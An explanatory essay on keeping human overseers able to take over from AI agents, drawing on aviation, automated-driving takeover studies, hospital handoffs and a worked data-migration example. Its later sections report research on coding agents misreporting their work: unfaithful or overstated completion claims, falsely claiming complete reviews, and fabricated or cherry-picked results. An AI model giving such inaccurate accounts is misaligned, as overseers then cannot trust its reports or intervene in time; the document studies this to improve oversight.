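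The design of the stall warning made the stall harder to recognize. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the measurements that the warning depended on, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid again and the warning resumed. Lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the alarm to someone who did not know how the warning worked.

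The captain, the closest parallel to an engineer whom an agent wakes at night, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute but was still near the altitude at which he had left it, so he could not tell from the altitude alone that it had climbed and stalled in between. The BEA concluded that he would have needed to question the co-pilots about the sequence of events, and that the urgency prevented this. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, but like them, he never identified the stall.

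The co-pilots were still following the flight when the autopilot disconnected, so the crash does not prove the out-of-the-loop effect. About two minutes earlier, they had changed course, probably to avoid bad weather, and they had warned the cabin crew about turbulence. The BEA attributed their confusion to several causes, including surprise, poor displays and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Pilots who had been flying by hand all along would also have lost their airspeed readings. They would already have had the aircraft under control when that happened, but it is impossible to know whether this would have prevented the crash.

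Other crews had misunderstood similar failures and survived. The BEA studied earlier cases in which airspeed readings failed during cruise and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. Misunderstanding a failure does not have to be fatal if a person's first actions do no harm. On Air France 447, the pilots' first actions made the situation worse and left them less time and capacity to work out what was wrong.

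The BEA saw this as a flaw in how the industry planned for emergencies. Designers had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but a crew that fails at one is likely to fail at the other. An engineer can get into similar trouble by trying to repair a migration before she understands it. If she restarts the agent's last script, she may copy a thousand orders twice and have two faults to fix. She would do better to start with a simple, practised step that is safe under almost any diagnosis, such as closing the shop to new orders.

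### Keeping the overseer involved in the work

Onnasch and colleagues found no ideal medium degree of automation in their 18 experiments, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some additional risk. Partial automation had for years been a popular answer to the out-of-the-loop problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains that researchers assumed a medium degree would provide much of the benefit while keeping people sufficiently in the loop. Which parts of the work the person keeps may matter more than how much is automated.

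A company should test joint planning before relying on it to help engineers keep track of what an AI agent is doing. An engineer who has helped to plan a migration should understand it better, but planning jointly may worsen performance. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people control a simulated process and varied how the person and the computer divided the work of monitoring it, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This result may not carry over to language models, which can discuss a plan in a way that the computers of 1999 could not.

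Endsley and Kaber also found that people had higher awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected the option. This conflicts with the later advice to keep people choosing actions, and may mean that a lighter workload sometimes leaves people better able to follow events. Letting the computer carry out the actions helped most while everything worked, but people who took no part in carrying them out recovered less well when the automation failed.

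An engineer could stay involved in a data migration by moving the first hundred records herself and leaving the other hundred thousand to the agent. She would learn where the records are, what a successful transfer looks like and which commands she would need to take over. This would take perhaps half an hour, but it would teach her little about problems that appear only later.

Decisions can also come in stages, with the agent investigating and the person deciding at a few important points. Military aviation offers some support for this. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer located and identified a target while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation. This suggests that keeping one important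 decision can keep a person engaged, though faster responses don't show that the pilots understood the situation well.

In the migration, the agent could first find every program that uses the old database. The engineer would decide in which order to move them, and the agent would move one and report the result before she decided on the next. This may be practical for five decisions in an evening, but not for five hundred. To get the benefit of active processing, she should choose before she sees the agent's recommendation. If the agent recommends an order first and she only has to click "continue", she is just answering a permission prompt again.

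Even an involved overseer's awareness depends partly on what the software displays. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that human factors specialists should focus on how interfaces show what automation is doing, including when it works as designed but the result is still dangerous. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which tests the idea in a nuclear simulator, describes the aim as making the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly observable. Reviews suggest that such designs can improve awareness and help people recover from failures, although Skraaning and Jamieson have called for less enthusiasm about them.

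A log of commands is a poor display by this standard because it records actions and leaves the reader to infer their effects. A better display for the migration would show which database each program is using, which changes are irreversible, and what the agent will do next. The row for the invoicing program would show the mismatch that was missing from the log. The display should also show someone in the captain's position how the system reached its present state.

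To find out whether any of this works, a company would have to measure awareness itself, which the experiments on coding agents described so far did not do. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded which defects programmers resolved and how confident they were, but a programmer can miss a defect while knowing exactly what the agent is doing. Researchers are also looking for measures that do not require freezing a simulation. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recorded electrical brain activity from 29 people and changes in blood oxygen in the brain from 24 while they performed a complex task or monitored automation. The automation was not an AI agent, and few engineers would want to wear such sensors at work.

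An agent is easier to freeze mid-task than an aircraft. A company could pause an agent at a random safe point, hide its log and ask the engineer which database new orders are going to, why the agent changed the last setting and what will happen at six o'clock. These questions match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and the company can check the answers against the system's records and schedule. If engineers who take staged decisions answer no better than those who approve prompts, the extra decisions are not improving their awareness.

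## How much time a takeover needs

An engineer who can work out what her agent has done may still not have enough time to work it out. Suppose the agent moving the shop's customer records calls her at two in the morning. Her takeover time runs from that call to her first deliberate control action, such as holding back the invoices due out at six. The time budget runs from the same call to the point when a correct response would come too late. She can succeed only if her takeover time is shorter than the time budget.

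During the takeover, the engineer has to notice the call, reach the controls, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes similar stages for a driver, who perceives a warning, makes sense of it, chooses a response, returns hands and feet to the wheel and pedals, and then steers or brakes. These stages can overlap. A driver may grab the wheel while still looking around, and the engineer may read the agent's message on her phone on the way to her desk.

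### How quickly drivers take the wheel

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments in which a total of 4,556 people took over from an automated car. Only five used a real car, and nearly all the others used simulators. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. In one of the faster experiments, people only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest experiment, people had a 60-second countdown.

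To find out what makes people faster or slower, the researchers compared conditions within the same experiment.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
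| Reading or watching something, hands free | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |

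Age made no consistent difference to how quickly drivers took over, even though older people generally have slower reactions. One possible reason is that drivers do not always take over as fast as they can. If they have time, they may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. Older drivers may also be more cautious, and so take over promptly even when they don't have to.

An earlier review, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), found the same effect of the time budget. Drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when researchers allowed 3 seconds, 2.05 when they allowed 4, 2.69 when they allowed 6, and 3.04 when they allowed 7. A measured takeover time therefore depends partly on the budget the researchers chose, so it does not show how much time people need.

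The 2.72-second average also understates how long drivers take to respond in real driving. It leaves out drivers who never responded and so had no takeover time. Most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, and people are about a second faster the second time. But drivers may feel less urgency in a simulator than on a road, which could make them slower in the simulator.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* misreads 2.72 seconds, the average time people took just to begin responding, as the generally accepted minimum for regaining control safely. Some cars give drivers far less time. In tests of two real cars that the same paper reports, the request to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

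Most of these experiments involved some urgency, but many real handoffs do not, such as when a car nears its planned motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers at a simulated 70 miles an hour without any emergency. The drivers watched the automation or read a newspaper, and a prompt to take over or hand back control came every 30 to 45 seconds. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

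Drivers who were reading took over more slowly, and their times varied more. They were sitting at the controls, knew that prompts were coming and had been driving themselves less than a minute before. The engineer has none of these advantages, so her takeover times could easily vary more than theirs.

Eriksson warned against using results from emergencies to decide how much warning drivers need in ordinary handoffs. With only seven seconds' warning, for example, drivers may swerve or brake harshly. That may be acceptable when it avoids a crash, but it needlessly endangers other road users if the car was only approaching an exit.

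### Hands before understanding

Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel long before they know what is happening on the road. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) describe an earlier simulator study in which drivers looked up from another task after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 and checked the mirrors after about 3. These actions don't show whether the drivers understood what they saw.

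A better test is whether drivers look for dangers that are not yet visible, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, tested this in a simulator. Drivers did another task for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. They then had to take control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Eye movements showed that a comparison group, who drove the whole way themselves, detected nearly 40% more hazards than drivers with 4 seconds of warning. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as the comparison group.

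In another simulator experiment, 50 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. They looked at an average of 29% of the hidden hazards when they had 4 seconds of warning, and 47% when they had 6. None of the hazards developed into an emergency, so a driver could miss every one and still appear to have taken over successfully.

Lu and colleagues measured how a driver's knowledge of the road builds up. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. The accuracy of the positions improved little after 7 to 12 seconds, but knowledge of the speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. In Endsley's terms, participants could perceive where the cars were fairly soon, but needed longer to learn the speeds, which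 they would have to know to anticipate where the cars would go next.

People may do better in an emergency than these clips suggest, because they have a reason to concentrate. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) therefore repeated the test with 32 people and added clips in which a stationary car blocked the lane. The danger made no noticeable difference to how well people reconstructed the scene, except in one-second clips. There it made them worse, probably because they stared at the obstacle and neglected the mirror.

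But drivers may not need a complete picture. In the same experiment, people who reconstructed the scene more accurately were only somewhat more likely to choose the right response. A driver avoiding a stationary car needs to know whether the next lane is free, but the speed of a car 80 metres ahead in the far lane may not matter. Similarly, the engineer might be able to hold back the invoices without knowing everything the agent did overnight.

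### Unsteady driving after a takeover

Takeover time ends with the first deliberate action, but drivers need longer to drive normally again. Lu and colleagues cite two simulator studies, from 1998 and 2014, which suggest that steering and speed may take up to 20 or 40 seconds to fully stabilize. Most of the takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected are much shorter, so a car may be poorly controlled for some time after the driver has officially taken over.

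*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Measuring only takeover time would have counted these as fast responses. The paper also cites researchers who found that drivers could hardly ever regain stable control in some situations, and who recommended that the car stop itself in those situations without asking the driver for help.

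A driver can take over quickly and still handle the car badly because there is too much to do. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. Drivers who were more aware of the situation generally responded sooner, but how well they then drove depended more on their spare capacity, meaning how far their abilities exceeded the demands of the task.

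An engineer who has just taken over a migration may also make more mistakes until she learns how the agent arranged the work. If her first command has to be correct, the company should give her time to check it before it takes effect.

### Adding a buffer

How much time should a car give its driver? After reviewing 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, proposed a simple rule:

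time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is extra time for manoeuvring after taking control and for errors in the prediction. In the studies that recommended a time budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended budget was for what happens after the driver takes control. Recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments commonly use a budget of 7 seconds, but some of the studies found this too short for drivers to become properly aware of the situation.

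Liang and colleagues expect takeover performance to follow an upside-down U as the time budget increases. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time improves their driving up to a point, then brings little further benefit. If the request comes much too early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it, or become annoyed at having to take over for no visible reason.

The researchers hypothesised this curve from many different experiments and have not yet fitted it to data. A time budget that is too short can cause a crash, while one that is too long mostly makes the takeover less efficient and less comfortable. The best budget varies between people and situations. In one study, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15. In another, 7 seconds was too long at 80 kilometres an hour but suitable between 100 and 130.

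The same three researchers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint, had earlier tested buffers directly in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). In a simulator, 57 drivers travelling at 100 kilometres an hour had to steer around a collision ahead. In heavier traffic, they braked harder and were more likely to feel that they had too little time. The researchers concluded that buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds gave the best results.

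However, every driver in the experiment had the same 7-second budget, so only those who took control within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. These drivers may have done best because they were more skilful or alert, not because they had more time left. Researchers would have to vary the budget to separate these explanations.

### Why an average is not enough

A company that bases its time limit on average takeover times will give many of its overseers too little time. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the average takeover time in a condition and how much individual times varied, so when people are slow on average, some of them are usually very slow.

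The experiment with the 60-second countdown shows how much this matters. Its average was 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. These two numbers do not show how many people took longer than any particular time, so the calculation needs an assumption about how the times were distributed. Takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side, and a lognormal distribution has this shape. It means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ and a mean μ:

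σ² = ln(1 + (9.3 / 19.8)²) ≈ 0.199, so σ ≈ 0.446

μ = ln(19.8) − σ² / 2 ≈ 2.886

The share of people who need longer than a budget b is then

1 − Φ((ln b − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Time budget | Share of people who have not taken over in time |
|---|---|
| 19.8 s (the average) | 41% |
| 25.8 s (the average plus 6 s) | 21% |
| 37 s | 5% |
| 60 s (the whole countdown) | 0.3% |

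A time budget equal to the average would therefore be too short for about two people in five. The share is less than half because a few very slow people raise the average above the typical person's time, which is about 18 seconds here. Adding the 6-second buffer to the average would still leave about a fifth of people without enough time to take over at all. The budget would have to be about 43 seconds for 95% of people to take over and then have 6 seconds to act.

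Using a bell curve instead of a lognormal distribution would barely change the time needed to cover 95% of people, lowering it from 37 seconds to 35. The choice matters more for the slowest people. Covering 999 people in 1,000 would take about 71 seconds under the lognormal distribution and 49 under the bell curve, and an experiment with a few dozen participants cannot show which is closer to the truth.

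The 37 seconds also don't show how long drivers need, because participants could see that they had a minute, and some probably used it to finish what they were doing. With a 30-second countdown, many would have been quicker. A car designer would have to test several countdowns to find the shortest one that nearly everybody can manage safely.

### The ten-second rule for automated cars

Some drivers will not respond however much time they are given, perhaps because they are asleep or ill. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires cars with automated lane keeping to handle this. It covers systems that drive for long periods at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

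When such a system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand", and any built-in screen the driver was using for something else switches off. If the driver does not take over, the car slows down and stops in a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting this, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. Systems approved for more than 60 kilometres an hour must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

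Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed more than 20 seconds to take over, so the 10-second rule doesn't mean that drivers can take over safely in that time. The rule works because the car keeps driving while it waits and stops if the driver is too slow. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, so it also has to detect most problems well in advance.

Stopping on a motorway carries some risk, but usually less than driving on without a competent driver. The rule may soon cover fewer cars, because a 2026 proposal would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the United Nations' broader regulation on automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026).

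### Driving times that do not carry over to agents

A company cannot use any of these numbers for its AI agents. The 2.72-second average comes from people who were sitting at the controls of a machine they had driven for years. An overseer may be in a meeting or in bed, and may have to find a computer and log in before she can intervene.

The 7 to 12 seconds that people need to learn where the other cars are will not apply to the engineer either. A driver can see most of what matters through the windows and in the mirrors, while the engineer has to read a record that may be incomplete and very long. At 240 words a minute, it would take half an hour to read the 7,230 words that Magentic-One's agents exchanged over one trivia question.

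The 6-second buffer is for steering around an obstacle and is unrelated to how long it takes to cancel a payment or repair a database. The 10-second rule suits only a machine that can stop itself. An agent may be able to do that too, but only if stopping leaves its work in a safe state.

Some of the patterns seen in drivers are more likely to hold. People will probably respond faster to a ringing phone than to a message that appears silently on a screen, and faster if they have done it before or know that a call may come. Some responses will probably take much longer than most. But the fact that practice saved drivers one second, or a third of their time, doesn't mean it will save an engineer the same amount.

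### Working out a time budget for an agent

The company can still use Liang and colleagues' rule if it supplies its own numbers. The time budget starts when the call goes out and ends at the next irreversible action, whether the agent or something else takes it. In the migration, that action is the invoicing program sending out faulty invoices at six, which will happen even if the agent has stopped.

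The takeover time includes everything between the call and the engineer's first control action:

takeover time = finding the person + opening the controls + reading the record + deciding

The buffer covers the time her action takes to work, and any repairs that she has to finish before the deadline. The company therefore needs

time budget ≥ takeover time + buffer

for nearly all calls, and not only for an average one.

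In a fast case, an agent has issued a batch of refunds twice, and an alarm alerts the engineer at her desk. The payment service will send the duplicates in two minutes even if the agent stops. In a slow case, she is asleep when the agent calls at two about the migration, four hours before the invoices go out. All the times below are assumed for illustration.

| | Duplicate refunds | Faulty invoices |
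|---|---|---|
| Time budget | 120 s | 240 min |
| Finding the person | 15 s | 20 min |
| Opening the controls | 20 s | 10 min |
| Reading the record | 50 s | 50 min |
| Deciding | 20 s | 10 min |
| Average takeover time | 105 s | 90 min |
| Buffer | 15 s for the cancellation to take effect | 40 min to copy the missing orders and check them |
| Time left on average | 0 s | 110 min |

The engineer can cancel the duplicate refunds only if she takes no longer than average to take over. Suppose her takeover times are lognormal and vary as much, relative to their average, as those of the drivers with the 60-second countdown. She will be too late in 41% of cases. To succeed in 95% of cases, she needs about 1.9 times her average takeover time, or 198 seconds, plus 15 seconds for the cancellation. The payment service would have to hold refunds for just over three and a half minutes instead of two.

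Her chances are much better with the invoices, even though she has to wake up first. On the same assumption, 95% of her takeovers would take no longer than 170 minutes. Adding 40 minutes for the repair brings the total to 210 of the 240 minutes available. The agent could call as late as half past two, but a call at four would probably come too late for a full repair.

This calculation uses the spread of drivers' takeover times, which may be far too small for someone who has to wake up. If the standard deviation of her takeover time were as large as the average, the company would have to allow about 250 minutes for the takeover alone to cover 95% of calls. It would then miss its target even with the call at two. Her takeover time would also include any time she spends on another agent's problem first.

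The company can do more to lengthen the time budget than to speed up the engineer's response. Zhang and colleagues similarly thought that new kinds of warning signal in cars might save little time, and suggested sensors with a longer range. An agent could do the equivalent by checking its plan and the company's schedules for irreversible actions before it starts. If it had found the six o'clock invoices at ten in the evening, it could have asked the engineer about them before she went to bed.

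The engineer can also give herself more time. As soon as she sees that the invoicing program is reading the wrong database, she can hold back the invoices and repair the records in the morning, if the customers can wait. Holding back the invoices takes less understanding than repairing the records, so she could do it much sooner.

If she does not answer, software should hold the invoices, as a car stops when its driver does not respond. The software has to start early enough to finish, so if stopping the invoicing program safely takes ten minutes, it must begin by ten to six. For an action that follows within seconds, such as deleting a database, calling a person is too slow, and the agent has to wait for permission before it acts.

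To replace the assumed times with measured ones, the company could make unannounced test calls and time each takeover from the call to the first correct action. It should time the takeover as a whole, because adding up the slowest result for each stage would exaggerate the total. It would need 59 calls to have a 95% chance that the slowest takeover exceeds the time within which 95% of takeovers finish, since the chance of all 59 finishing within that time is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. Test calls during office hours would reveal little about how long engineers take at two in the morning. Few engineers would agree to 59 calls at night, so the company would have to divide them among its staff.

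## Passing the context from agent to human

In the migration example, the engineer spent 50 of her 90 minutes reading the agent's record. A good message could save her much of that time. Context transfer means giving the overseer the goal, history, present state and open risks of the agent's work. When the agent calls, the engineer needs to know:

- the goal she gave the agent, with any limits she set;
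- what the agent has done so far;
- the present state of everything the work affects, including programs that the agent never touched;
- what the agent does not know or has not checked;
- which actions nobody can undo, including any that are about to happen;
- what she can do now, and what each option would cost;
- how long each option stays open, and what will happen if she doesn't answer.

### Two messages about the same migration

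Suppose the engineer's phone wakes her at two in the morning with this message:

> Customer migration is 96% complete and all checks have passed. Work has paused because of a minor inconsistency in a downstream service. Continue?

All of this could be true except the word "minor". But the engineer can only decide whether to trust the agent. She does not learn that the "downstream service" is the invoicing program, or that it will send faulty invoices at six, so she might reasonably leave her answer until the morning. If she replies "yes", the agent will copy the remaining records and the invoices will still be wrong.

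A better message would be:

> Do you want to hold the 6:00 a.m. invoices? If you do not answer, they will go out without any orders placed since 11:20 p.m., and this cannot be undone. I am moving the shop's customer records to a new database without closing the shop. I have copied 96,000 of 100,000 records, and the old records are intact. At 11:20 p.m. I switched the website to the new database, but the invoicing program still reads the old one, which lacks 64 orders so far. The migration is paused, but the shop is still open. I have not checked whether the warehouse program also reads the old database. Holding the invoices takes a minute, but customers would get them late. The other option is to copy the missing orders to the old database and check them, which takes 40 minutes and would have to start by 5:20.

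The engineer can read this message in about a minute, then either hold the invoices and go back to sleep or get up and repair the records. She also knows to ask about the warehouse. The message doesn't list the 4,000 remaining records or the commands for moving them, so she would still need the full record to finish the migration by hand, but she can read that after she has held the invoices.

The agent can write the better message only if it has found out which database the invoicing program reads, because no message format helps with a problem the agent has not noticed.

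### The I-PASS study of hospital shift changes

Doctors face a similar problem when they hand over patients at the end of a shift. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that trained junior doctors on children's wards to use a standard format called I-PASS. The name stands for five elements, each with a rough equivalent in the migration.

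| I-PASS element | Equivalent in the migration |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Urgent, because faulty invoices go out at six |
| Patient summary | The goal, the work done and the present state |
| Action list | Copy the missing orders, then move the remaining records |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the warehouse also reads the old database, stop its deliveries |
| Synthesis by receiver | The engineer restates the problem and her plan before she acts |

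The researchers counted errors for six months before the hospitals introduced the programme and for six months afterwards, at the same time of year. Nurses searched medical records and incident reports for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Spoken handoffs took about the same time, averaging 2.4 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 minutes after it.

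The study had no control group of hospitals, so other changes may have contributed. Harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 events per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after, which makes it less likely that patients were healthier in the second period. However, the nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were in, and the two physicians agreed on only about 70% of their classifications.

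Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, the most common kind, hardly changed. A later study of the same format in orthopaedic surgery, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), found that eight of nine elements of the handoff documents were still better after 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary tract infections. These have many causes besides poor handoffs, so a real benefit could be hard to detect.

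A company should not expect the same improvement from giving its agents a template. The hospitals also provided a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, and feedback from senior doctors who observed handoffs, and the study can't separate the effect of the format from the effects of this training. The doctors were also receiving patients from trained colleagues whom they could question face to face. If the engineer restates the problem to her agent, she may discover that she has misunderstood its message, but not that the message is false if the agent itself is mistaken.

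### How long programmers take to resume their own work

Programmers often have to resume a task after an interruption, and many prepare for it. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes.

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber measured how long programmers took to resume work, using about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. A new session began after at least 15 minutes of inactivity. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included code edits, and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

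The programmers spent part of this time looking around the code. In more detailed data from 12 of them, they began editing without first visiting another part of the code in only 7.5% of sessions. On average, they visited seven places. When they returned to the last function they had edited, they made a change within a minute 35% of the time, compared with 16% when they had looked elsewhere first. Harder tasks may have required more looking around, so this difference does not show that the looking caused the delay.

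Some of the programmers were probably starting new tasks rather than resuming old ones, so Parnin and Rugaber treat the programmers' times as an upper limit on how long resuming takes. That limit doesn't apply to the engineer, because she has to take over work she has never seen, while the programmers were mostly returning to work they knew. If she has to finish the migration herself, she may need more than fifty minutes to read the agent's record.

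Small visual cues can help people resume an interrupted task. Parnin and Rugaber cite an experiment in which people took longer to restart if the mouse pointer had moved from the last button they clicked to a corner of the screen. They suggest that programming software could highlight recent changes or replay the last few minutes of work, but did not test these ideas. An agent's message could similarly link to the setting that sends orders to the new database, so the engineer doesn't have to search for it.

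### How accurately agents report their own work

If the engineer had time to check the agent's message against the full record, she would hardly need the message, so she has to rely on a summary by the agent whose work is in question. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers with the records of the agents' work. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more. Some unsupported claims may have been true, so the share of reports containing a falsehood may be lower than 37%.

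The researchers also examined 339 claims from cases where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted a problem. About 69% of these claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version.

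Mistakes like these are hard to spot because most of the report is true. The engineer would see that the tests had passed and that the service was running, and might not ask which version was running. These examples include only false claims that users noticed, and the ones they missed may be of a different kind.

Resolving a disputed claim took, on average, about four more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. Half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes, but the slowest tenth took more than 32. These times exclude what users spent reading and thinking between messages. In the earlier example of the duplicate refunds, the engineer had two minutes, so a false message would probably leave her no chance of stopping them.

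Users complain about the same problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports involved agents misdescribing what they had done. One user found that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files, although it said it had. Because the study collected failures, this percentage does not measure how often agents misreport their work in general.

An agent can also mislead its overseer about how much it has checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to do jobs such as auditing a billing service's security, and to report how they had scoped their review. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although all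 the files would have fit in each model's working memory at once.

The agents admitted leaving files unopened in only 19.6% of the incomplete runs. In 52.8% they falsely claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% they did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew to look further.

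Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The rates may be much lower for ordinary work, and developers have since released newer models. But OpenAI had already tried to train an earlier model to admit failure, and the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Agents that were made to delegate to subagents opened more files but were no more candid about the ones they had missed.

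A report can also be accurate but leave out what matters. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the records of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the record, even though it had to name only broad types of action, such as reading or editing a file.

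A summary is supposed to leave out most of the steps, so these figures alone do not show that the reports were bad. But reports left out about as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in those that did not, so the engineer can't tell from the amount of detail in a report whether something has gone wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans the agents had stated earlier. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actual work. An engineer who approved a plan at 10 p.m. might recognise it in the agent's message at 2 a.m. and be wrongly reassured.

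This study and Yang and colleagues' used the same public collection of coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code, so they do not independently confirm each other. But agents that do scientific research have similar problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases the benchmark's developers inspected. It also cites tests in which agents repeated nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result and barely mentioned that they had selected it.

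### A correct result from the wrong procedure

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four parts: knowing what a system can do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. They argue that intervention depends on the other three. A handoff message mainly helps the overseer observe what the agent has done, and their fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory shows how a summary can look reasonable and still fail to do this.

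The agent used one fly to represent a whole group. It chose a fly with a lot of labelled data and in effect copied that data for the others. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". If the agent had reported only that it had calculated the group's average speed and that the result was within tolerance, a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

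A table with one average for each fly would have exposed the shortcut, because all but one row would have been missing or identical. The message should therefore include intermediate results that only the correct procedure would produce. In the migration, these could be hourly order counts for each database since the switch. A total could look right by chance, but an engineer would quickly notice three hours with no orders in the old database.

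The laboratory's leg-movement classification task shows another way to make a procedure easy to check. One possible method treats a leg as moving if its speed is above a fixed cutoff. A trained classifier might use more information, but Ryo could see the cutoff as a line on a graph and compare it with the leg's speed. The agent also had to match the speeds to a second file recording when the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless while a fly is grooming itself. Shading the walking periods on the same graph let Ryo see whether the two files roughly lined up, but not whether they were off by a single frame.

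### Interfaces that shorten review

Better software could help the engineer search the full record instead of relying on the agent's summary. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface for following long agent runs and a test of it with eight people. Compared with an existing dashboard, the interface helped them answer questions about how an agent had spent its time 59 seconds sooner, and questions about the files it had produced 74 seconds sooner. This would save useful time for an engineer with several such questions, but the test measured how quickly people found information, not whether they recognised that an agent had made a mistake.

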